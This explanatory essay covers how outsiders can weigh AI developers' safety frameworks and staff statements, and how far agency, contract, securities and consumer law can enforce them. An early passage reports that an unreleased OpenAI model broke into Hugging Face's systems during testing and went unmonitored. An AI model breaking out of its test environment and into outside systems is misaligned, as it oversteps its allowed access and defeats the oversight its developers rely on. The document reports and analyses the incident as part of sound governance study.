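# How outsiders should weigh statements by AI lab staff against official safety policy

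## Who speaks for an AI developer, and what an outsider wants to know

Developers of the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish many statements about safety in policies, technical reports and company blogs. Their staff also speak publicly about safety, sometimes going further than the official policy and sometimes casting doubt on it. Outsiders such as regulators, customers, journalists and voters cannot look inside the company and have to decide how much weight each statement deserves.

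In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down its own work, and several people explained why. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another model, Astra, seemed close to being able to carry out major cyberattacks with little human help. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a blog post published under OpenAI's name alone, the company reported a two-week pause in part of its training and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports what individual leaders said. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thought it was "a good time to slow down". Mia Glaese, the safety lead, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said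 OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

They all discussed the same events, but Altman gave an opinion, Glaese described the state of the company that day, and Pachocki explained a past failure. The blog post mixed reports of what OpenAI had done with plans for what it would do next.

### Safety frameworks

People usually measure such remarks against the company's safety framework, a document in which an AI developer says how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. The framework starts from capability thresholds, which describe abilities a model might gain that would make it much more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research). A model is Critical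 for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

The developer attaches safeguards to each threshold. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025 it had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, so it committed to "halt further development" until it had. The companies also have the right to amend their frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic each call theirs a "living document", and Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

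Some parts of a framework are more binding than others, so an employee who says "it's in the framework" could mean several different things. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two columns of measures beside each threshold. One holds what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other holds what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A separate roadmap contains goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic introduced the policy as "a public commitment" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but now calls it "our voluntary framework". OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk does not meaningfully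 rise, and it stays more protective than the rival.

Each company now has two frameworks. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish a framework, and both companies wrote a new document to comply. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The two documents differ in scope. According to the overview on Anthropic's website (Anthropic 2026), the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which are not among the RSP's thresholds.

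OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal document, sets a lower bar for severe risk than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The legal document's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the voluntary one's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document describes Critical cyber capability in nearly the same words, as "Tier 3", but omits the instruction to halt development. In it, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. So OpenAI's most demanding promise is in the voluntary document. The two documents also overlap, since the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of who decides on deployment.

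### Who approves what

Frameworks are only part of what an outsider reads. Roughly from the most formal to the least, the sources are these:

| Source | Who approves it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Board and stockholders | Board and stockholders, by a vote and a new filing with the state |
| Safety framework required by law | At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process and a board committee sees material changes | The company, which has to publish the change |
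| Voluntary safety framework | At Anthropic, the board, after consulting an outside trust; at OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate | The same people, at any time |
| Risk report or system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and dangers) | At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the RSP approve risk reports; at OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate takes the decision that the reports inform | The company, usually in a later report |
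| Company blog post | Management, under no procedure in either voluntary framework | Management, in a new post |
| Executive's essay or interview | The executive | The executive |
| Employee's post marked as a personal view | The employee | The employee |
| Anonymous leak | Nobody with authority to speak | The source or the journalist; the company can only dispute it |

The certificate of incorporation is the hardest document to change and has the least to do with any particular model, but a company's constitution shows outsiders who will take part in changing its policy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects some of the directors and can in time appoint a majority. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees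 both frameworks, belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation states that Bret Taylor chairs both that board and the company's board, so the oversight is not fully separate from the company.

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have different powers over their companies' voluntary safety frameworks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision afterwards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP, can only propose a change, and the board has to approve it. So when Altman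 talks about changing the Preparedness Framework, he can make the change himself, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would need his board's approval to change the RSP.

Most of the facts are in the risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If that reasoning depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report too. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and would notice if the public version were misleading, which is a real check, though an internal one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an independent research institute, welcomes the reports and notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

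Outsiders often can't tell from any of these texts who would answer for a failure. For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 safety-related documents from three AI companies and found responsibility spread across companies, users and governments, with accountability left unclear. They relied on close critical reading rather than counting, and they were already sceptical of corporate power, but their complaint fits the table above, where the lower half has no procedure at all.

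A leak or press report doesn't settle things either when the company denies it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article that The Next Web updated on 18 August with the company's response. The Next Web still treated the dissolution as fact in its article on the training pause, dated the same day.

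### Three questions about one statement

When outsiders ask whether they can believe an AI developer's statement, they are combining three questions. The first is whether the statement binds the company, meaning that a court or regulator can act on a breach, or that a breach would hurt the company more than compliance would. The second is whether it predicts what the company will do, whether or not anyone could enforce it. The third is whether it gives outsiders a fact they could not otherwise see, such as a test result.

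A statement often tells outsiders something about a developer without committing the developer to anything. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large variation between tasks. This is an estimate of current use, so OpenAI would break no commitment if its engineers found a way to do the same monitoring with 5%. The estimate is a little useful for prediction, because a company that has paid for a system will probably keep using it. The Next Web overstated the figure by calling it "a fifth of the machine", and wrongly concluded that it was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to.

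How much weight a statement deserves depends largely on whether it is a report of fact, an opinion, a forecast or a promise. In May 2023 a senator asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months or longer, and AI Impacts (2023) reprints his answer in a collection of statements by AI companies. Altman reported that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plan to start within six months. He gave his opinion that an open letter calling for a pause had the wrong frame. He also made a forecast, saying "I expect there will be times" when OpenAI would find something it did not understand and need to pause, but he did not promise to pause. Although the forecast came true in August 2026, it deserves little credit because he named no date or trigger, so almost nothing could have proved him wrong.

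Official documents also contain forecasts, which readers easily mistake for promises. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later it had still not made the update, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's forecast was wrong, but it had not promised an update by then.

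An interpretation is a claim about what a text means, and even careful readers can get that wrong. One RSP threshold concerned AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could refer to the growth of AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic (2026) amended the wording to make clear that it meant capabilities. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on such points. A researcher who explains online what a clause means may well be right, and may even have helped draft it, but the company will act on the officer's reading.

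A company's statements can also be opinions rather than commitments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star". Saying that documentation should be required expresses a view about good practice. To make it a promise, OpenAI would have to add something like "we will not train without it".

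### "We will pause if the test fails"

Suppose a developer is about to test whether a new model can help people build a weapon, and someone at the company says, "We will pause if the test fails."

Suppose the board adopts the sentence as policy and publishes it. This is about as binding as a company's own word gets, though the board can still repeal it. Managers must now follow it, staff can report breaches, and if the sentence also goes into the framework that the law requires, a regulator may be able to act on it. It is a decent prediction, but the board will probably learn the result from the managers who want to ship the model, which makes it less reliable. It also contains almost no new information about the model, since directors do not run tests.

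Now the chief executive says the same thing in an interview. It is unclear, perhaps even to the speaker, whether this is a promise or a forecast. It binds less than the board's rule, because no procedure enforces it and the chief executive can say something different next month. Over the short run it may be a better prediction than the rule, at least at a company like OpenAI, where the chief executive makes the final decision on deployment. But it is no longer worth much if the chief executive leaves, or if the model fails the test in the same week as a rival's launch.

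A researcher who posts the same words does not bind anyone. Neither company's framework gives an individual researcher the power to stop a training run, and "we" may mean only that the researcher's own team would argue for a pause. But a researcher who runs the test may know things that the board and the chief executive do not, including whether anyone has defined what counts as failing, whether the model is close to it, and whether the engineers have prepared for a stop. If that researcher then posts that the model has failed, the post is more useful to an outsider than the board's resolution, provided it is true.

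All three speakers also leave "pause" undefined. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller-scale training continued. An employee at the time could have truthfully said either that OpenAI had paused training or that it was still training.

### "Views my own"

Many employees of AI companies put a line such as "views my own" on their social media profiles. It tells readers that the company has not approved their posts, and makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they reasonably took a post for an official company statement. The disclaimer is relevant to the first question, whether a statement binds the company, but it mostly confirms that a researcher's post would not do so anyway.

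The disclaimer has much less effect on the other two. It doesn't change what the speaker knows or turn a report into an opinion. For example, "the run stopped on Tuesday" is true or false whatever disclaimer is in the speaker's profile. For prediction, the speaker's position matters more than the disclaimer. A chief executive who offers a personal view that the company ought to slow down can act on that view, so an outsider should take it seriously. The same view from a junior engineer is evidence about the mood among the staff.

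The disclaimer also doesn't prove that the employee is independent. An employee who posts under it still has a salary, colleagues, usually shares in the company, and a duty to keep its secrets, all of which can shape what they write and leave out. Contracts can add to the pressure by forbidding criticism of the company. Anthropic commits in the RSP not to impose such non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This removes one reason for silence, so a personal post by Anthropic's staff is somewhat better evidence than one by staff at a company whose contracts forbid criticism.

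## Agency and contract law: when one person's words bind a company

A company can act only through people, so the law needs rules about whose words count as the company's own. In the United States, these rules come from agency law, which judges have mostly made case by case and which varies a little between states. Courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the rules published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Lawyers call the company the principal and the person acting for it the agent.

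Suppose a researcher, the head of safety and the chief executive of an AI developer have each told outsiders, "We will pause if the test fails." The test then fails, training continues, and someone wants to hold the company to what they heard.

### Whose words count as the company's

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to take a step when she reasonably believes, because of something the company has said or done, that it wants her to take it. That authority may come from a board resolution, a job description or the job itself, since the head of a department may do what running one normally requires. The researcher almost certainly has no actual authority to promise outsiders that a training run will stop, because companies hire researchers to run experiments. The head of safety may well have the power to halt a run, but that is different from the power to promise an outsider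 that she will. The chief executive normally has both powers, within limits the board sets. Altman, who makes OpenAI's deployment decisions, probably has actual authority to promise a customer that OpenAI will hold back a model. Amodei could probably promise to stop a particular run at Anthropic, but he would need the board's approval if the promise amounted to a new rule in the RSP.

Outsiders usually can't see what a company has told its staff, so the doctrine of apparent authority protects those who reasonably believe that a speaker can commit the company. The belief must be based on something the company itself said or did. The speaker's own assurance doesn't count, because otherwise any employee could gain power over the company by claiming to have it. A researcher who writes "I can confirm on the company's behalf that we'll pause" therefore doesn't gain apparent authority by saying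 she speaks for the company. It would be different if the company's press office had been referring journalists' questions about pauses to her.

Job titles complicate this. When a company publicly appoints a head of safety, outsiders will naturally suppose that she speaks for it on safety. A testing firm that had dealt with her for a year, and had seen the company honour her earlier assurances, would have a decent argument that her promises bind the company. But AI developers also publish who makes safety decisions. Anyone who has read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has reason to doubt a promise from someone other than the chief executive or a delegate. By publishing its procedure, a company partly protects itself against its staff's promises. Courts generally let outsiders assume that a chief executive can make the ordinary agreements of the business, while a step like selling the company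 needs the board's approval. An open-ended promise to stop developing the main product looks more like selling the company than like signing a supply contract, so an outsider who is offered one would do well to ask whether the board has approved it.

A company can also adopt a promise after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. It can do this in words or by conduct that makes sense only if it agrees, such as taking the benefit of a deal. If the company knew the important facts, the promise then has the same effect as if the speaker had had authority from the start. Suppose the researcher tells a hospital, in the company's name, that the company will pause if the test fails. If the sales team forwards her message to the hospital and the company signs the contract that follows, that looks like ratification. An executive who "likes" her post has done much less. A company can ratify only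 what someone did, or claimed to do, on its behalf. Someone who marks a post "views my own" makes no such claim, so a company that later endorses the post is making a new promise of its own.

Under estoppel, a narrower rule, a company that never suggested the speaker had authority may still lose the right to deny it if the company carelessly caused an outsider to believe in the authority, or knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The outsider must also have acted on the belief in a way that left it worse off. Suppose the head of safety tells the testing firm that training will stop for three months in the spring so that the firm can examine the model. The firm turns away other clients, and the company's lawyers, who have seen the emails, stay silent. The firm may have a claim. Someone who read about the pause in a newspaper and felt reassured doesn't, even if the speaker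 was the chief executive.

### Why authority is not enough

All these rules settle only whether the words count as the company's. Companies, like people, make plenty of promises that no court will enforce.

First, the promise has to be definite. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the same institute's summary of contract law, a court must be able to tell from the terms whether there was a breach and what remedy to give. "We will pause if the test fails" is weak by this standard, because a judge could not tell from the word "pause" alone whether a partial stop like OpenAI's in August 2026 would keep the promise. A definite version would name the test, the failing score, the training that has to stop and the person who may restart it.

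A contract also requires each side to give something in exchange for what it gets. Readers of a company's blog give nothing for the promises in it. Customers pay, but for a service on written terms, and commercial contracts commonly include a clause making the written document the whole agreement. A customer who wants the safety framework to be enforceable has to get it written into the contract. A government department or a large bank might manage that, but most customers couldn't.

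Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, courts will sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain because someone relied on it. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the usual statement of the doctrine, requires that the company should reasonably have expected someone to act on its promise, that the person did act on it, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. An engineer might qualify if she quit a secure job and moved across the country because the chief executive had written to her that the company would stop training at a stated danger point. But section 90 also lets the court limit the remedy to what justice requires, which often means repaying what the person lost. If she won, she might recover her moving costs and some wages, but the court would be much less likely to order the company to stop training.

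Most outsiders who could sue are therefore people who deal directly with the company, such as employees, customers, investors and business partners. Others can sue on a contract only if its parties intended to give them a right to its benefit. It isn't enough that they would be better off if the company kept its word. Because everyone is better off if a developer holds back a dangerous model, hardly anyone can claim that the promise was made to them in particular. Safety frameworks exist largely to protect the general public, which has about the weakest claim to enforce them under contract law. Regulators may have better tools in the statutes on misleading statements and published frameworks.

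### Pacific Bell's job-security policy

Employees are in a stronger position, because they give their work in return. The closest legal analogy to a safety framework that a company can revise is a California case about a policy for employees. In 1986 the phone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change" that would materially affect its business plan. In January 1990 the chief executive warned that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 the company announced that the policy would end the following April, and replaced it with a layoff scheme that offered severance pay and better pensions.

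Sixty former managers sued Pacific Bell. Fifty-two had signed away their claims and lost. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that the change described in its policy had occurred, so the question for the other eight was whether the company could end the policy without that change. A federal appeals court referred that question to the California Supreme Court, which ruled for Pacific Bell 4–3. Justice Chin (2000), writing for the majority in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, held that an employer may end such a policy if it is of indefinite duration and has been in force for a reasonable time. The employer must also give reasonable notice and preserve benefits employees have already earned, such as pensions.

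Chin treated the policy as a unilateral contract, in which only one side makes a promise and the other accepts by acting. He reasoned that the managers had accepted the policy by staying in their jobs, and had accepted the new terms by staying on after Pacific Bell changed them. The managers objected that a promise the company could cancel whenever it liked was no promise. Chin answered that Pacific Bell had to obey the policy until ending it, and that the managers had benefited from its protection in the meantime.

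The judges disagreed most sharply about the words "so long as". If the condition that followed had been an event anyone could check, the policy would have lasted until that event. The majority thought nobody could reasonably measure a material change to a business plan, so the condition set no limit on when Pacific Bell could withdraw, and the company could end the policy on notice. Chief Justice George, dissenting, pointed out that even Pacific Bell had not called the condition unmeasurable. The company had also assured its managers that the phrase was "not intended to be an 'easy out'". He thought the ruling made such a promise "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". Courts elsewhere have split over the underlying question, though most agree with Chin. Arizona's supreme court required employees' consent to a change even though the handbook reserved the employer's right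 to amend it.

If a safety framework were a contract under California law, *Asmus* would let the developer weaken it, but only openly and only for the future. Until the change took effect, the company would have to comply with the old text. Pacific Bell gave its managers more than five months' notice before ending a policy that had lasted about six years, while Anthropic has revised its RSP every few months on average. A developer that deleted a threshold the week before a model crossed it would struggle to show that it had given reasonable notice. OpenAI's right to adjust its safeguards depends partly on what a rival has released, which outsiders could more or less check, and partly on the overall level of risk, which they mostly couldn't. After *Asmus*, the condition that outsiders can check looks like the more dependable limit.

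But the analogy soon fails, because nobody in *Asmus* disputed that the policy had become part of the managers' contracts, and the public has no contract with an AI developer that could include a framework. Notice also protects the public less than it protects employees. A manager who disliked Pacific Bell's new terms could look for another job, but people whom a model might harm have no comparable way to leave. Chin's point that the managers had the benefit of the policy while it lasted is also less convincing for a pause commitment. A promise to stop at a danger point takes effect only when a model reaches that point, which is also when the company has most reason to drop the promise. George made much the same complaint about job security that an employer can withdraw in a downturn.

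The analogy works better for an AI developer's own staff. Anthropic's commitment about non-disparagement terms, for example, gives its employees something of value and may encourage them to stay. An employee who sued Anthropic over that commitment would be in a similar position to Pacific Bell's managers, although she would still have to show that she could reasonably read a "voluntary framework" as part of her contract.

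### When an employee's words are evidence

A statement that doesn't bind a company can still be used as evidence against it. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, but Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an opponent's own statements. A plaintiff suing a company may use statements that the company made or adopted as true, and statements by someone it authorised to speak on the subject. The rule also covers what an employee said, while still employed, about a matter within the scope of the job, even if the company hadn't authorised the employee to speak about it.

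The treatise chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says, "I'm sorry. I should not have been drinking." Many courts used to exclude such remarks from a case against the employer because the driver had no authority to make damaging admissions on its behalf. Under the modern rule, courts admit the remark because it concerns driving, which is the driver's job.

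Suppose a researcher who runs an AI developer's safety tests posts, "The model failed on Tuesday and we carried on." The post doesn't commit the company to anything, but a plaintiff could show it to a jury as evidence that the model failed. Writing "views my own" above it would make little difference, because the rule depends on her job and not on the company's permission. The same post from a recruiter would probably be inadmissible, because testing models isn't a recruiter's work. If the researcher had posted it a month after resigning, the plaintiff would normally have to call her as a witness. An anonymous leak is even harder to use, because the plaintiff needs some other evidence that an employee wrote it.

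A party can use the rule to introduce its opponent's statements but not its own, according to teaching notes from Indiana University's law school, so a developer couldn't use it to introduce its own blog posts as proof that a model was safe. Admitting a statement also doesn't settle whether it is true, and the company's engineers could still testify that the researcher had misread the results.

### Musk v. OpenAI

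The biggest test so far of whether an AI developer's early promises bind it was Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit status. Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, claiming they had taken his money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, accusing it of helping them break their word.

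Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out much of the evidence in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. In September 2017 Musk emailed the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word that he would also like to continue with it. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, adding, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there.

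Musk had asked for a firm commitment and got an expression of enthusiasm, which may explain why his contract claims went badly. At a February 2025 hearing, the judge remarked that his donations were a lot of money to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). In March she refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but called it a "toss-up" whether they had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In May she dismissed the claim that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract, in a ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). She let Musk continue to argue for an implied contract, which a court infers from how people behaved, but at that stage his account only had to be legally plausible.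 He dropped that claim in October, when the judge made him choose between it and a claim for unjust enrichment, so no court decided whether the founders' conduct had created a contract.

The main remaining claim was about charity. A gift to a charity for its general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, can create one that the charity must respect. OpenAI argued that Musk had given for its general purposes. In the order on FindLaw, the judge left for trial whether Musk had attached conditions, but held that he could sue as a donor. This was a real gain for donors, because until 1964 only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. It would do little for outsiders who want to enforce a safety promise unless they have given money to a charity for that purpose. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation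 with investors, has few, if any, such donors.

The judge also let Musk's fraud claim go to trial, because a promise that the speaker never means to keep can count as a false statement of fact. Brockman's notes, though not promises themselves, were evidence of what he had intended when he reassured Musk. Musk testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that OpenAI's leaders were swindling him, and OpenAI replied that he couldn't have relied on assurances he didn't believe. Critics who sued an AI developer over a safety promise would face a similar objection, because the less they trusted the promise, the harder it would be to show that they had acted on it. The court never resolved the point because Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

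The jury then heard three weeks of evidence on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and wanted Altman and Brockman removed. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's money had come without conditions. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

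The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, so the outcome depended on what Musk knew, or should have known, before August 2021. He said the breach was not complete, or at least he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, when OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019.

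Because the jury stopped there, it did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also left open whether Microsoft had helped with a breach and whether Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether founders' emails can bind a company.

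The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal might be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, and the question of when Musk learned of the change is largely factual.

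Time limits could matter just as much for safety promises. Musk argued that OpenAI had moved away from its nonprofit form gradually, so he could not have seen the full extent of the change until 2023, but he still lost. Someone suing a developer that had loosened its safety framework over many versions might have the same problem, because the time limit could start running from an early revision, when the change still looked too small to sue over.

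## Laws against misleading statements and laws that enforce published safety frameworks

An outsider suing for breach of contract has to show that the company made them a promise, but laws against misleading statements require only that the company said something false about a matter important to the people the law protects, such as investors or customers. Suppose the head of safety at an AI developer tells a conference, "We run this test on every model before release." She has promised nothing, but if the company skipped the test on its last two models, her statement was false and someone may have a claim.

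Laws against misleading statements are most useful against false reports of fact. They are harder to apply to a promise such as "We will pause if the test fails", which is false when made only if the speaker doesn't mean it or already knows the pause won't happen. Musk's fraud claim against OpenAI was based on this idea. California's SB 53 goes further and penalises a large developer for departing from its own published framework.

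### Who "makes" a statement to investors

In the United States, the main rule against lying to investors is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, or leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones.

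In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court narrowly defined who "makes" a statement. An investment adviser had helped write the prospectuses of the Janus mutual funds, which suggested that the funds discouraged a kind of rapid trading that hurts long-term investors. Shareholders in the adviser's parent company said the adviser had secretly allowed such trading. The court held 5–4 that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over what it says and whether to issue it. The funds were legally separate from the adviser and issued the prospectuses, so the court treated the funds as the maker of the statements and the adviser as a kind of speechwriter.

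Eight years later, in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the court limited the protection this gave to people who pass on someone else's words. Francis Lorenzo, a banker, emailed investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew it had valued its total assets at less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the text, so Lorenzo was not its maker. But the court held that a person who knowingly spreads a falsehood to defraud investors breaks other parts of the same rule.

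Under these two decisions, a company that publishes a system card makes the statements in it, including any paragraph a researcher drafted. If she posts the same paragraph on her own account without anyone's approval, she is its maker, and "views my own" helps the company prove that. If the communications department wrote the post or could have stopped it, the company is much more likely to count as its maker. An employee who forwards a safety claim to investors knowing that it is false could be liable no matter who wrote it. Courts usually treat what a chief executive or other senior officer says in the course of the job as the company's own statement.

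### Why codes of conduct are often puffery

A safety framework resembles a corporate code of conduct, and investors who sue over broken codes usually lose. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned in 2010 after the company concluded that he had violated its ethics code, partly through inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors by promoting the code while Hurd was breaking it. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled for the company. It reasoned that a code sets out how a company wants people to behave and doesn't imply that everyone always does. It added that companies effectively have to adopt such codes, so it would be odd to treat every breach as securities fraud.

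The appeals court in New York reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Regulators then found serious failures and barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers in some of its plans. The court called the lawsuit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and thought the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

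Specific statements are riskier for the company. In 2014, the same New York court let investors sue JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, over a prospectus that described its pollution-control equipment and the environmental teams it kept on duty around the clock. The investors said JinkoSolar was failing to prevent serious pollution at the time. The court held that a company that describes its precautions in such detail may also have to disclose when they aren't working.

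An AI developer that says it is "committed to responsible development" has therefore said almost nothing an investor could sue over. A claim such as "Our monitoring covers all internal use of the model" can be checked and could turn out to be false. After *Hewlett-Packard*, even a detailed framework might not count as a claim that the company always follows it. That reasoning would not protect a company that separately stated, for example in a risk report, that it had followed the framework.

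### "Funding secured"

On 7 August 2018 Elon Musk, then Tesla's chairman and chief executive, posted on Twitter, "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." Tesla's share price rose more than 6% that day. Musk had talked to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but the SEC said they had not agreed on a price or other essential terms. It sued him for fraud in September, and he settled two days later without admitting or denying the charge. He paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for three years.

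The SEC also charged Tesla, but for lacking disclosure procedures rather than for fraud. A listed company must have procedures for deciding what it has to disclose and for checking that its disclosures are accurate. Tesla had none for Musk's posts, even though it had told investors in 2013 that it might announce important news through his Twitter account and had encouraged them to follow it. Tesla paid another $20 million and agreed to oversee what Musk said in public.

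Investors sued over the same post and lost. The judge ruled before the trial that Musk's words were untrue and that he had been reckless, but in February 2023 a jury found him and Tesla not liable.

The charge against Tesla is probably more relevant to AI developers than the one against Musk. If a listed developer tells investors to look for safety news on its chief scientist's account, a profile line saying the views are personal will do little to separate the account from the company. The developer would also need someone to check the posts, even if none of them were false.

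### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that it fooled anyone. It presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material.

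The best precedent for enforcing a voluntary safety framework is the FTC's treatment of privacy policies. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated companies that publish a privacy policy and then ignore it as deceptive, even where no law required them to have one. "We will not sell your data" counts as a claim about the company's practices, so the FTC can act on it without showing that a contract exists. The same reasoning could cover "we will not release a model at this level without these safeguards". A developer would answer that customers care what happens to their own data, but few choose a chatbot because of a policy on biological weapons.

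The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. The agency gets an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. The investigation lets the FTC compare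 what the companies told the public with their internal records, though it does not by itself establish that either company broke the law.

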